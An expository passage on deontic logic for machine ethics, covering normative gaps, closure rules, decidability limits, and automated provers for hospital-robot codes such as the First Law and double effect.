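These results concern the hardest formulas of a given length, and many useful formulas are far easier to decide. HOLMS usually answers its test queries within seconds, or a few minutes at most, on a mid-range laptop, although it is not optimized for speed. But such small tests, like the earlier timings for SDL, give little evidence of performance on a theory with millions of formulas.

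A robot with a deadline therefore needs a time limit on its prover and a rule for what to do when time runs out. If the rule is to treat a timeout as a no, the effect depends on the question. A robot that asks whether an action is permissible will sometimes refrain from something it was allowed to do, while one that asks whether an action is obligatory will sometimes neglect a duty. Neglecting a duty may be the more dangerous mistake for a robot nurse with a dose due at midnight.

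A hospital could use a larger computer overnight to prove which duties follow in each situation the designers foresee. During the shift, the robot would then only have to recognize which situation it is in.

Another way to save time is to answer an easier question. Lyon and van Berkel mention a program by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas that takes a model and an obligation and checks whether the obligation holds in the model. The program does not have to consider every possible model, but someone has to supply the one it uses. For Yara's trip, the model would have to specify whether there is a bus, even if nobody has looked at the timetable.

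## Whether every action receives a verdict

A theory can be consistent and decidable and still give no verdict on some actions. Consistency means that the theory never yields contradictory verdicts. Decidability means that a procedure can always determine, without searching forever, whether a given verdict follows from the theory, but the answer can be no for every possible verdict on an action. A code with two rules is enough to show this.

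Suppose that under a hospital robot's code, harmful acts are forbidden, and harmless acts that someone has requested are permitted. The robot is considering three actions:

- **a**: giving a patient a double dose of a sedative, which is harmful
- **b**: fetching a glass of water, which is harmless and which a patient has requested
- **c**: moving an unlabelled box out of the corridor, about which the robot knows nothing

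For each action x, the code contains two formulas:

- harmful(x) → Fx
- (requested(x) ∧ ¬harmful(x)) → Px

The facts are harmful(a), requested(b) and ¬harmful(b). Modus ponens gives Fa and Pb, so the double dose is forbidden and fetching the water is permitted.

Two models differ on whether the robot may move the box. Each has only one acceptable world, in which the robot fetches the water and does not give the double dose. In the first model, moving the box is harmful, and the robot leaves it alone in the acceptable world. In the second, moving the box is harmless, and the robot moves it in the acceptable world. The code and the facts are true in both models, so the theory is consistent. Moving the box is forbidden in the first model, so Pc does not follow from the theory. It is permitted in the second, so Fc does not follow either.

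The theory is also decidable, because it is a finite list of formulas in SDL. A prover can therefore establish, in a finite number of steps, that neither "moving the box is forbidden" nor "moving the box is permitted" follows from the theory.

### Permitted or forbidden

SDL nevertheless proves that moving the box is permitted or forbidden. In terms of O, Pc ∨ Fc is ¬O¬c ∨ O¬c, a tautology of the form "not p, or p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related theorem, that everything is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

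A theory can prove "p or q" without proving p or proving q. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient's blood is Rh-positive or Rh-negative without knowing which, and this doesn't help the doctor choose blood for a transfusion. The robot's theory proves Pc ∨ Fc but neither Pc nor Fc, because a theory proves only what is true in all its models, and Pc is false in some models while Fc is false in others.

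### Complete codes and gaps

In *Normative Systems* (1971), Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed a method for finding the cases that a legal code fails to settle. Their main example, which Navarro and Rodríguez summarize in *Legal Indeterminacy* (2014), comes from Argentine law. It concerns when someone who got real estate from a person who did not own it must return it to the owner, and when they may keep it.

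The method starts with the properties that the code treats as relevant. Sucar explains in *Regla de clausura y contingencia del derecho* that n properties define 2ⁿ elementary cases. If the law considered whether the holder paid and whether the holder and the seller each acted in good faith, there would be eight cases. A *normative gap* is a case for which the code has no solution.

The robot's code has two relevant properties and therefore four cases:

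| | Requested | Not requested |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | forbidden | forbidden |
| Harmless | permitted | no verdict |

Learning more about the box may therefore not produce a verdict. The code yields one if the robot finds out that moving the box is harmful, or that moving it is harmless and someone has requested it. If moving it is harmless and nobody has requested it, the code still yields no verdict.

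Alchourrón and Bulygin would call the robot's ignorance about the box a *gap of knowledge* and the empty cell in the table a normative gap. They also describe a *gap of recognition*, in which the facts are known but a vague concept leaves it unclear which case they belong to. The robot might know everything about waking a sleeping patient except whether that counts as harm. In all three situations the theory entails neither permission nor prohibition. The robot can fill the gap of knowledge by looking inside the box, but someone has to add a rule to fill the normative gap or sharpen a definition to fill the gap of recognition.

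Alchourrón and Bulygin require a solution to settle both the action and its omission, by making the action obligatory, forbidden or optional. A permission alone is not enough. By this standard, the case where water is requested and harmless is also a gap, because Pb leaves open whether the robot may leave the patient without water.

They regard completeness as a rational ideal. A legislator who makes n properties relevant should decide all 2ⁿ cases that those properties define. This exercise is useful for a robot's designers, because the table above makes the gap easy to see.

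A code can be complete, giving a verdict on every action, without being good. Suppose a robot's code counts the needle prick of a vaccination as harm. The code then forbids a vaccination that the patient has requested, because it doesn't consider the benefit. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this an *axiological gap*, meaning that the code has a solution for the case but ignores a distinction that should have mattered. Barca (2020) points out in *Mind the (legal) gap* that an inconsistent code is also complete, because it entails every verdict.

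Writing a rule for every case may also be unrealistic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, think it impossible for experts to do so, and propose that a customer-service chatbot learn the missing rules from examples that a trainer has labelled. In their illustration, the first example is an unethical answer, and the program generalizes from it that every answer is unethical. After seeing an acceptable answer, it narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. By the fourth example, it has a second rule, against spreading false beliefs.

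The trainer labels that fourth answer acceptable although it exploits the customer's emotions. Dyoub and colleagues say that it is unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness, but neither of the two rules learned by then would rule out an answer that did only this. Learned rules can fill gaps, but the verdicts they add depend on the examples used to learn them.

### Completeness implies decidability

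Completeness and decidability are related, but the implication runs only from completeness to decidability. Suppose a theory T meets three conditions:

- T is consistent.
- Some program can list T's axioms one by one, even if the list never ends.
- For every action x in its scope, T proves Fx or T proves Px.

Then some program can decide, for every action x in the scope, whether T proves Fx. Like the semi-decision procedure for a complete logic, it lists every possible proof and answers yes if one ends in Fx, but it also answers no if one ends in Px. Since the list of axioms may be infinite, the program works in stages. At stage n it examines only the finitely many proofs that have at most n lines, have at most n symbols per line, and use only the first n axioms.

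The program always stops, because T proves either Fx or Px and the search would eventually reach any given proof. Its answer is also right. If it finds a proof of Px, T cannot also prove Fx, since Px means ¬Fx and T is consistent.

The same argument, with any formula p and its negation in place of Fx and Px, shows that a consistent theory with listable axioms is decidable if it proves or refutes every formula in its language, even if the underlying logic is undecidable. However, the proof sets no limit on how many stages the program needs, so a robot might wait a very long time for a verdict, although one is certain to arrive.

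The converse is false. The hospital robot's theory is consistent and decidable but has no verdict on the box. SDL with no code is a simpler counterexample, since it is also consistent and decidable but has no verdict on any of the three actions.

The theorem also implies that a theory with listable axioms and undecidable prohibitions must have a gap. A theory with undecidable prohibitions cannot be inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every formula, so a program could decide its prohibitions by always answering yes.

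### A label for every action

There is still a way to classify every action with an incomplete theory. Label an action "forbidden" if the theory proves that it is forbidden, and label it "permitted" otherwise. If provability from the theory is decidable, this labelling has three properties:

- It is *total*, meaning that every action gets a label, because a proof of the prohibition either exists or does not.
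- It is *single-valued*, meaning that no action gets both labels, for the same reason.
- It is *computable*, because a program can decide whether the proof exists.

For the hospital robot, the double dose gets the label "forbidden", while fetching the water and moving the box both get "permitted".

None of the three properties depends on consistency. An inconsistent theory proves every prohibition, so each action gets exactly one label, "forbidden". In SDL, consistency ensures that an action and its omission never both get this label. If they did, the theory would prove both O¬x and O¬¬x, a conflict of duties that SDL treats as a contradiction.

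The labels also yield the three traditional classes. An action is forbidden if it is labelled "forbidden", obligatory if its omission is labelled "forbidden", and optional if neither is. In a consistent theory, every action falls into exactly one class.

If provability is only semi-decidable, every action still has a label, but a proof search can confirm only the label "forbidden". A robot that treats a timeout as permission may carry out a forbidden act.

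### Weak and strong permission

The robot's theory does not prove that moving the box is permitted, even though that action gets the label "permitted". Legal philosophers call an action *weakly permitted* by a theory if the theory does not prove that it is forbidden, and *strongly permitted* if the theory proves that it is permitted. Fetching the water is strongly permitted, and moving the box is only weakly permitted.

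Alchourrón and Bulygin use the distinction between weak and strong permission to answer a well-known argument that the law cannot have gaps. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted, so every action is either forbidden or permitted. As Barca explains, they reply that if "permitted" means weakly permitted, the principle is trivially true and closes no gap, since it only repeats that the law does not forbid the action. If it means strongly permitted, the principle is true only of a legal system that is already complete or contains a closure rule, and whether a system contains one is a matter of fact. Beirlaen and Straßer (2013), in *Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions*, quote Bulygin's conclusion that completeness is a contingent question.

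The confusion is easy to make in SDL because the formula ¬O¬c → Pc, read as "if moving the box is not forbidden, it is permitted", is a theorem, since Pc is defined as ¬O¬c. But to derive Pc from this theorem, the robot would need a proof that moving the box is not forbidden. It has only the absence of a proof that moving the box is forbidden, which cannot serve as a premise.

Beirlaen and Straßer therefore use a logic in which a formula with O or P means that a norm exists, and P has its own axioms instead of being defined in terms of O. "Not forbidden" then means that no norm forbids the action, so the principle that such actions are permitted is not true by definition. They omit this principle because it would rule out gaps. Åqvist (2008) gives axioms for related systems in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*.

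Since people usually assume that norms have no gaps, Beirlaen and Straßer also strengthen their logic to avoid gaps and conflicts whenever possible. But assuming there is no gap about the box implies only that moving it is either strongly permitted or forbidden, and the robot would still need to determine which.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction matters in practice. Barca reports that Manuel Atienza and Juan Ruiz Manero argue that a court must reject a claim against someone whether the law expressly permits their conduct or does not regulate it. A robot that acts on its labels likewise treats the water and the box the same way.

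The two kinds of permission behave differently when someone changes the code. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that robots may not move unlabelled boxes. Moving the box was only weakly permitted, so it becomes forbidden and nothing else changes. If the hospital instead adds a rule against fetching water, the theory proves both Pb and Fb and is inconsistent. The designers might prefer the contradiction, because a consistency check would alert them that the new rule cancels a permission someone deliberately granted.

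### Closure rules

The label "permitted otherwise" is a *closure rule*, a rule that settles the status of actions the other rules don't cover. Žarnić, in *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities*, quotes von Wright on three ways to do this: permit whatever is not forbidden, forbid whatever is not permitted, or require the agent to ask the law-giver, as when a robot consults its overseers. Castro, Cassano and colleagues (2019) formalize the first two in *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning*, and their applications include autonomous computing systems.

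Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, recommend choosing between default permission and default prohibition according to the action. They think it more reasonable to permit simple acts such as walking or sitting by default, and to forbid sensitive ones such as sharing personal information. In their example, Karli tells an AI agent, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." The agent may then tell her husband under either default, but it may tell her employer, whom she never mentioned, only if the default is permission.

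The designers then have to decide which default applies to each action, which can also be unclear. Reading a patient's name aloud in a waiting room is a simple act of speaking, but it also discloses that the person is a patient.

### Permitting whatever is not forbidden

The permissive rule allows any action that the designers overlooked. Lyon and van Berkel describe a compliance check that uses this rule. In their example, Yara again ought to get to Kai's place before noon (⊗n), and she can go on foot or by car. The algorithm checks whether the premises imply a duty not to take the car (⊗¬car). They do not, so taking the car complies.

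The drive complies only because no premise connects the car with any duty. The premises do not imply that the car will get Yara there on time. If the road were closed, so that driving made her late, the designers could add □(car → ¬n), and the duty not to drive would follow. Without that formula, the drive passes the check whether or not the road is open. It would also pass if she had to steal the car from a neighbor, since the theory contains nothing about theft.

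The theory does not prove that Yara is permitted to take the car, either. In one of its models her only obligatory choice is to drive, and in another her only obligatory choice is to walk, so taking the car is weakly but not strongly permitted. Lyon and van Berkel likewise caution that an action that passes the check may be merely compatible with the agent's duties.

Labels can also mislead in combination. Suppose a hospital's code forbids giving patients drugs they are allergic to, and a smudged chart shows that a patient is allergic to one of two drugs but not which one. Let d mean "the robot gives the first drug" and e mean "the robot gives the second drug". The theory proves Fd ∨ Fe but neither Fd nor Fe, so both actions get the label "permitted". One of the labels must be wrong, and a robot that relies on them may give the patient the dangerous drug.

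If the robot adds its labels to the theory as axioms, the theory becomes inconsistent, because Pd and Pe mean ¬Fd and ¬Fe. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found the same problem in databases. In 1978 he described the *closed-world assumption*, under which any basic statement that a database does not entail counts as false. This works well for a flight timetable, where a flight that is not listed does not exist. But if a database contains "p or q" and entails neither p nor q, the assumption adds "not p" and "not q", which makes the database inconsistent.

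Adding the labels can create false beliefs even when it causes no contradiction. Suppose the hospital robot adds Pc, its label for moving the box. The code contains harmful(c) → Fc, and Pc means ¬Fc, so the robot can now derive ¬harmful(c). Its lack of information about moving the box has led it to conclude that the move is harmless.

Adding the labels cannot cause a contradiction if the theory is consistent and reduces to a list of plain facts, duties and permissions, with no "or" or conditionals left over. Each action labelled "permitted" can then happen in some world where the robot fulfils all its duties. One model can include such a world for each of these actions and for each permission already in the theory, and all the labels are true in that model.

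For other theories, it is safer to use the labels only to control the robot's behavior, not in its reasoning. Barca reports a similar idea about courts from Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón, who argue that judges have a specific duty to reject a claim if the law does not regulate the conduct in question. A judge who follows this rule can decide the case without pretending that the legislature permitted the conduct. Restricting the labels to control still leaves the problem of the two drugs, so to be careful, the controller would also need to block any action that appears in an unresolved statement of the form "one of these is forbidden".

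### Forbidding whatever is not permitted

The restrictive rule gives a better result for the smudged chart. The theory does not prove that either drug is permitted, so the robot gives neither. But unlike the permissive rule, the restrictive rule can forbid both an action and its omission. The hospital robot's theory proves neither that moving the box is permitted nor that leaving it is permitted, so the rule forbids both, and the robot does wrong either way. Adding these two prohibitions to the theory would make it inconsistent, because axiom D implies that at least one of the two options is permitted.

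The rule also turns permissions into duties. Fetching the water is provably permitted, but the theory does not prove that the robot may refrain from fetching it. Refraining is therefore forbidden, which makes fetching the water obligatory. If a code granted a hundred such permissions, the robot would have to act on all of them, which might be impossible.

Von Wright considered the restrictive rule logically possible but perhaps less reasonable than the permissive one. Žarnić goes further and argues that, even by von Wright's own criterion, being logically possible does not make the rule rational. But a "nihilistic" system, which permits everything that could be either done or not done, also meets Žarnić's formal standard for an ideal system of norms. An empty code with the permissive rule is such a system, and it would be unsuitable for a hospital robot.

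The restrictive rule becomes workable if it applies only to acts, not omissions. Bringsjord and colleagues apply it this way when they require a robot to act only on a proof that the act is permissible. Olson and colleagues' agent likewise checks a plan before carrying it out but does not check the choice to do nothing. In their system, if Karli says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, sharing them becomes permissible, but the agent does not form an intention to share them.

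This avoids forbidding everything at once, but it favors inaction. If a patient falls and the code contains nothing about helping people up, the robot is not allowed to help. Designers would have to add explicit duties to act and permissions for the steps needed to fulfil them.

### Negation as failure

Programmers can write closure rules directly in *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming. It uses *negation as failure*, in which "not p" means that the program provides no way to derive p. The permissive rule for the box is a single line:

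- permitted ← not forbidden

The arrow points from the conditions to the conclusion, so this means "moving the box is permitted if there is no way to derive that it is forbidden". An *answer set* is a set of conclusions that the program supports. To test whether a set is an answer set:

1. Guess a set of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in the guess.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
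4. Derive everything that follows from the rules that are left. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

With the single rule above, the guess {permitted} passes. Step 2 keeps the rule because "forbidden" is not in the guess, and without its condition the rule yields "permitted". The guess {forbidden} fails because step 2 deletes the rule, and nothing follows from an empty program.

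As Dyoub and colleagues note, a program may have several answer sets or none. A program that contains both closure rules has two:

- permitted ← not forbidden
- forbidden ← not permitted

If the guess is {permitted}, step 2 deletes the second rule and the first yields "permitted". If the guess is {forbidden}, step 2 deletes the first rule and the second yields "forbidden". Both guesses pass, so the program supports either verdict on the box. Olson and colleagues avoid this by writing separate sets of rules for their two defaults.

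For a program with no answer set, imagine a shortcut through a hospital ward. Using it is permitted unless it is forbidden. But if it is permitted, everyone will use it and disturb the patients, so the hospital forbids it:

- permitted ← not forbidden
- forbidden ← permitted

There are four possible guesses, and all of them fail:

| Guess | What follows |
|---|---|
| nothing | permitted, forbidden |
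| permitted | permitted, forbidden |
| forbidden | nothing |
| permitted, forbidden | nothing |

Suppose one rule makes an action permitted if it is not forbidden, and another makes it forbidden if it is permitted. If "permitted" and "forbidden" are treated as unrelated statements and "not" as the classical ¬, the two rules are consistent and entail "forbidden". In answer set programming, however, they have no answer set, because each conclusion needs support from the rules. The only support for "forbidden" is "permitted", which requires that "forbidden" not be derivable.

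Both programs are decidable, since a program with n possible conclusions has only 2ⁿ guesses to test. But this means only that a computer can find all the answer sets, however many there are. In both programs, a conclusion depends on the failure to derive something that depends on that conclusion. A program made only of rules like these has exactly one answer set if it has no such loop. The earlier labelling avoids the problem because it tests what the original theory proves and never feeds the labels back in.

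Default logic, which Reiter also developed, has similar problems with rules that depend on one another. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give an abstract example with three rules. The rules could describe where a cleaning robot should start: in ward 1 unless it should start in ward 2, in ward 2 unless it should start in ward 3, and in ward 3 unless it should start in ward 1. These rules have no acceptable set of conclusions in Reiter's original logic.

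Piazza and Sabatini use a variant that records the assumptions behind each conclusion. If the robot concludes that it should start in ward 1, it has assumed that it should not start in ward 2, and no later rule may contradict this assumption. The example then has three acceptable sets of conclusions, one for each ward.

Piazza and Sabatini favor a *credulous* approach, which accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one acceptable set. They argue that a *skeptical* approach would exclude viable obligations too early. The credulous approach seems harmless for the cleaning robot as long as the robot picks one ward and doesn't switch.

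Credulous reasoning is riskier with the two closure rules. A credulous robot can justify moving the unlabelled box by choosing the answer set in which moving it is permitted, even though moving it is forbidden in the other. A skeptical robot accepts only verdicts that belong to every answer set. The two answer sets have no verdict in common, so the skeptical robot again has no verdict on moving the box.

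## What is lost when rules quantify over people and actions

In the example of the unlabelled box, the hospital robot's code has a pair of formulas for each of three actions. Designers could add more formulas, but they can't list the patients who will arrive next week. A rule about everyone needs a *quantifier*, an expression such as "for all" or "there is". Quantifiers make a code shorter and more general, but a prover may no longer be guaranteed to finish when the code contains them.

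### Asimov's First Law in logic

Isaac Asimov introduced three laws of robotics in a 1942 story. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest a formalization along these lines, where ∀ means "for all":

- ∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊗ₓ¬p))

In English, if x is a robot, y is a human and the state of affairs p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not hold.

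Propositional STIT logic cannot express rules that quantify over people and actions, because it has a fixed list of agents and its atoms are whole sentences. Designers could write a separate formula for each robot, patient and kind of injury, but the code would not protect a visitor missing from the list.

The formula is also more demanding than it looks. Suppose a patient arrives at the hospital with a broken leg, and let p mean "this patient has a broken leg". If the logic keeps the principle that ought implies can, the First Law leads to a contradiction for the robot R1:

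1. ⊗₁¬p (the First Law, applied to R1 and the patient)
2. ⊗₁¬p → ◇[1]¬p (ought implies can)
3. ◇[1]¬p (from lines 1 and 2)
4. □p (the leg is already broken)

Line 3 requires a world where the leg is not broken, but line 4 rules out any such world. If a hospital adopted this law, admitting a single injured patient would make its theory inconsistent. Designers could limit the law to injuries that the robot can still prevent, but the robot's obligations would still conflict when it could prevent either of two injuries but not both.

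The variable p causes a different problem, because *first-order logic* quantifies only over individuals, such as robots and patients, and p stands for a state of affairs. Bringsjord and colleagues avoid this by encoding deontic formulas as individuals. "R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end" becomes T(o(r1, n(term))), where n stands for "not", o for "ought to see to it that" and T for "is a theorem". They can then use a fast first-order prover.

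Such encodings can introduce contradictions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives an example. Moe owns a knife, and someone knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. First-order logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife" anywhere. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, it follows that the person knows that the killer is Moe, which contradicts the premise that they do not.

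### No general decision procedure

First-order logic is semi-decidable, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that it is undecidable. Turing showed how to construct a formula for any computing machine that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A program that decided provability could therefore determine whether any machine ever prints a 0, and Turing had already shown that no program can do this.

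The undecidability of first-order validity carries over to moral verdicts. For any first-order sentence S that does not mention duties, there is a code whose only rule is S → Fa, meaning that action a is forbidden if S is true. If S is valid, the code forbids a. If S is not valid, there is a model where S is false and a is permitted, so the prohibition does not follow. A program that could always determine whether a first-order code forbids an action could therefore decide whether any such S is valid, which is impossible.

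This rules out a single program that works for every first-order code. A particular code may still be decidable, and many are.

Any time limit that designers can calculate from the length of a theory is too short for the prover to find some provable verdicts. If a limit were long enough for all of them, a program could run the prover until then and answer no if it had found no proof. This would give a decision procedure for the logic, which is impossible because the logic is undecidable.

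Consistency also becomes undecidable in general. A program can confirm that a theory is inconsistent by listing its consequences until it reaches a contradiction. But no program can confirm the consistency of every consistent first-order theory, because alternating between the two programs would then decide first-order logic, which is impossible.

Model finders help only if there is a model they can find. Suppose a hospital has at least one robot and three rules about supervision:

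- Every robot has a robot that supervises it.
- No robot supervises itself.
- If x supervises y and y supervises z, then x supervises z.

These rules are consistent, but only a model with infinitely many robots satisfies them. With finitely many, the chain of supervisors would eventually loop, and some robot would supervise itself. A program that looks only for finite models would search forever.

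Quantifying over states of affairs or properties can make the problem worse. Pure second-order logic, which quantifies over properties, is not even semi-decidable, according to lecture notes from the University of Exeter. Any sound prover for it must miss some valid formulas, however long it runs.

### When Gödel's theorem applies

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns gaps in theories, not the time a search takes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it applies to any theory that meets three conditions:

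- The theory is consistent.
- A mechanical procedure can determine whether a formula is one of its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about adding and multiplying natural numbers, is enough.

Such a theory has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Adding that sentence as an axiom does not complete the theory, because the enlarged theory, if consistent, also meets the conditions and so has another sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. By contrast, one extra rule would close the gap about the unlabelled box.

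The theorem does not apply to every theory that uses numbers. The theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and so are the first-order theories of real-number arithmetic and Euclidean geometry. A robot that adds up doses or compares distances may need nothing stronger.

Even a theory that meets Gödel's conditions can have a verdict on every action. For example, it could contain Robinson arithmetic and a rule that permits everything. The sentence G, which the theory can neither prove nor disprove, would then not affect any verdict. G would matter under a rule that forbade an action if G is true and permitted it otherwise, but nobody is likely to write such a rule on purpose.

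Gödel's second theorem, which requires slightly more arithmetic than the first, implies that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A robot therefore cannot prove such a theory consistent using only the theory's own axioms. Its designers may still be able to do so by other means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia notes is possible for many theories.

### When a search fails

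A robot that acts only if its prover finds a proof that the action is permitted will sometimes fail to do something permissible. If it instead acts unless the prover finds a proof that the action is forbidden, it will sometimes do something forbidden. Faster computers can make these mistakes rarer, but they cannot rule them out if the logic is undecidable.

If the cautious robot's premises are true and its logic is sound, everything it does is permissible, but it can still cause harm by doing nothing. Suppose a patient is choking, and the robot needs a proof that it may press hard on the patient's abdomen, which could break a rib. If the search takes ten minutes, the patient may die, and a robot governed by the First Law would then have broken that law by waiting.

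The robot would do better to run two searches at once, one for a proof that an action is permitted and one for a proof that it is prohibited. If the theory entails either verdict, one search eventually succeeds. If neither succeeds before the deadline, the robot falls back on an action chosen in advance, such as calling a nurse. For a choking patient with no nurse nearby, the right fallback may be to press on the abdomen. Designers would have to choose the fallback for each kind of emergency, since a prover cannot.

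### Double effect on a computer

The adjudicator in the example of the former hospital applied the doctrine of double effect. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use, an action with both good and bad effects is permissible under five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
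4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation where the action is unavoidable.

They formalize the first four. The fifth requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which they leave to future work.

Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to first-order logic. It also represents which facts hold at which times. Their prover, ShadowProver, alternates between a first-order prover and rules for the operators. Before each call to the first-order prover, it replaces formulas about knowledge, intention and the like with plain atoms, which blocks the substitution that caused the contradiction about Moe.

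The program evaluates two scenarios in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills that person. Each death counts as −1, and an action's net benefit must exceed 0.5. Both actions meet this condition, because one person dies instead of two, a net benefit of 1. The program permits switching but not pushing, because pushing uses the person's death as a means.

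To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes every formula that mentions the individuals involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still comes about. Switching the trolley still saves two people when the person on the other track is removed, so that harm is not a means. The harm to the person who could be pushed is a means, because nothing stops the trolley once that person is removed.

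Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect". It can misclassify a harm when the victim also helps carry out the action. Suppose a guard pulls a lever to switch the trolley and gets an electric shock from it. The shock is only a side effect, but removing the guard from the theory leaves nobody to pull the lever, so the test classifies the shock as a means.

| | Switching | Pushing |
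|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the theory | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Test of whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios combined. Switching therefore took between two and three seconds in total, with only 39 formulas.

Some of the conditions depend on the absence of a proof. The program treats an action as not forbidden if the theory does not prove it forbidden, and a bad effect as unintended if the theory does not prove that the agent intends it. In an undecidable logic, no program can always confirm that there is no proof. In hard cases the program has to stop searching at some point, and if it then counts the condition as met, it may approve a forbidden action. A robot that acts only on a proof that an action satisfies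 double effect could therefore make the same mistakes as a robot that acts unless it finds a prohibition.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect undecidability to cause efficiency problems eventually. They suggest libraries of common proof patterns and are cautiously optimistic because software verification routinely overcomes such difficulties. But engineers who verify software can usually leave a proof running overnight, which is not possible for a robot that has only seconds to act in a trolley problem.

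The doctrine also requires access to the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An observer who sees only what the cars do could not tell them apart.

### Deontic logic inside higher-order logic

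Benzmüller and colleagues accept undecidability from the start in their LogiKEy framework, which expresses deontic logics in *higher-order logic*, where one can quantify over properties as well as individuals. A sentence such as "Dana returns the car" becomes a function that assigns true or false to each world. Op is then the function that assigns true to a world if p is true at every world acceptable from it.

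For SDL, designers only have to add the condition that every world has an acceptable world, which makes axiom D provable. Quantifiers need little extra work because higher-order logic already has them. Embedding system E, the logic of ranked worlds that can handle violations of data-protection rules, takes about 30 lines of code. The embedding is *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in system E if and only if its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

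Benzmüller and colleagues use Leon Henkin's interpretation of higher-order logic, in which "all properties" may cover only some of the possible properties. This makes validity semi-decidable again.

Their data-protection theory has quantified rules, including one that protects all data belonging to Europeans. But the version that Nitpick proved consistent allows only two people, Mary and Peter, and two pieces of data.

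A more ambitious example is the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs both, whatever the purpose, so Gewirth concludes that every agent must claim a right to them and accept that all other agents have the same right. Formalizing this requires quantifying over purposes. Benzmüller and colleagues doubt that a propositional version could avoid trivializing the argument. Automated provers helped to find and fix minor problems in Gewirth's argument, and the result is a computer-checked derivation from his premises.

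Another prover, LEO-II, found a contradiction that nobody had noticed in Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Provers for undecidable logics can therefore be useful for checking a moral theory before anyone deploys it. If the prover runs out of time during such a check, researchers can reformulate the question. A robot working alone at night would need a program to do this.

### Getting decidability back

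One way to regain decidability is to fix a finite list of individuals and replace each "for all" with its instances. Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues do this for the intensive-care example in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, with two robots and four worlds. Checking whether a complete description of a situation satisfies a theory then takes polynomial time. Completing a partial description is harder, although a proposed completion is easy to check.

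They also construct a ranking of the outcomes, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues simply supplied one. Their deontological ranking treats ending one patient's life support and delaying the other's pain medication as equally bad, so they break the tie with a utilitarian score. Delaying the medication scores 2 and ending life support scores 1. The program therefore ranks ending life support as worse, but only because the hospital gains less from it. Using finite domains makes the calculation manageable, but it does not make these inputs more reasonable.

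Designers need an upper limit on the number of individuals in a hospital. Knowing that the number is finite is not enough, because in 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide whether a first-order formula is true in all finite models.

Some codes provide such a limit automatically. Suppose every quantifier is a "for all" at the front of a rule, the code has no expressions such as "the supervisor of x", which generate new individuals, and the same individuals exist in every world. If such a theory has a model, removing every individual the theory does not name leaves another model, because a rule that holds for everyone still holds for those who remain. A prover then needs to consider only the named individuals, and the rules reduce to formulas of propositional SDL, which is decidable. The rule that robots ought to give the doses on their lists has this form, but "Every patient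 has a nurse" requires a nurse to exist, and that nurse might be one of the individuals removed.

First-order logic is also decidable if every predicate describes a single individual, as "x is injured" does, or if no formula uses more than two variables. The first restriction excludes "p is injurious to y", which we need to state the First Law. The second excludes the axiom that "later than" is transitive, which takes three variables to state.

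Restrictions that make first-order logic decidable may not do so once deontic operators are added. In 1962 Saul Kripke showed that quantified modal logic is undecidable even if each predicate describes only one individual. In a deontic logic, for instance, "it is permissible that x is on duty while y is asleep" relates x to y, although "on duty" and "asleep" each describe one individual.

Designers can also combine fast and slow methods. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a set of slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), presents a stack of reasoning systems. A fast but inexpressive layer first checks whether each situation needs ethical reasoning. Cases it flags go to a layer that looks for similar past decisions, and harder cases go on to the deontic cognitive event calculus. This saves time, but a moral problem that the fast layer misses never reaches the provers.

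### Four million formulas

Bringsjord and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a robot's theory would contain at most four million formulas. Writing out the instances of one general rule could reach that limit. With 40 robots, 200 patients and 500 possible injuries, the First Law alone has four million instances.

However, the number of formulas in a theory is a poor guide to how hard it is to reason with. A database can easily handle four million facts about which patient is in which bed, but Robinson arithmetic is undecidable with only seven axioms. The estimate seems reasonable for a theory made up mostly of plain facts, but neither the trolley simulations nor the data-protection experiments come close to testing it.

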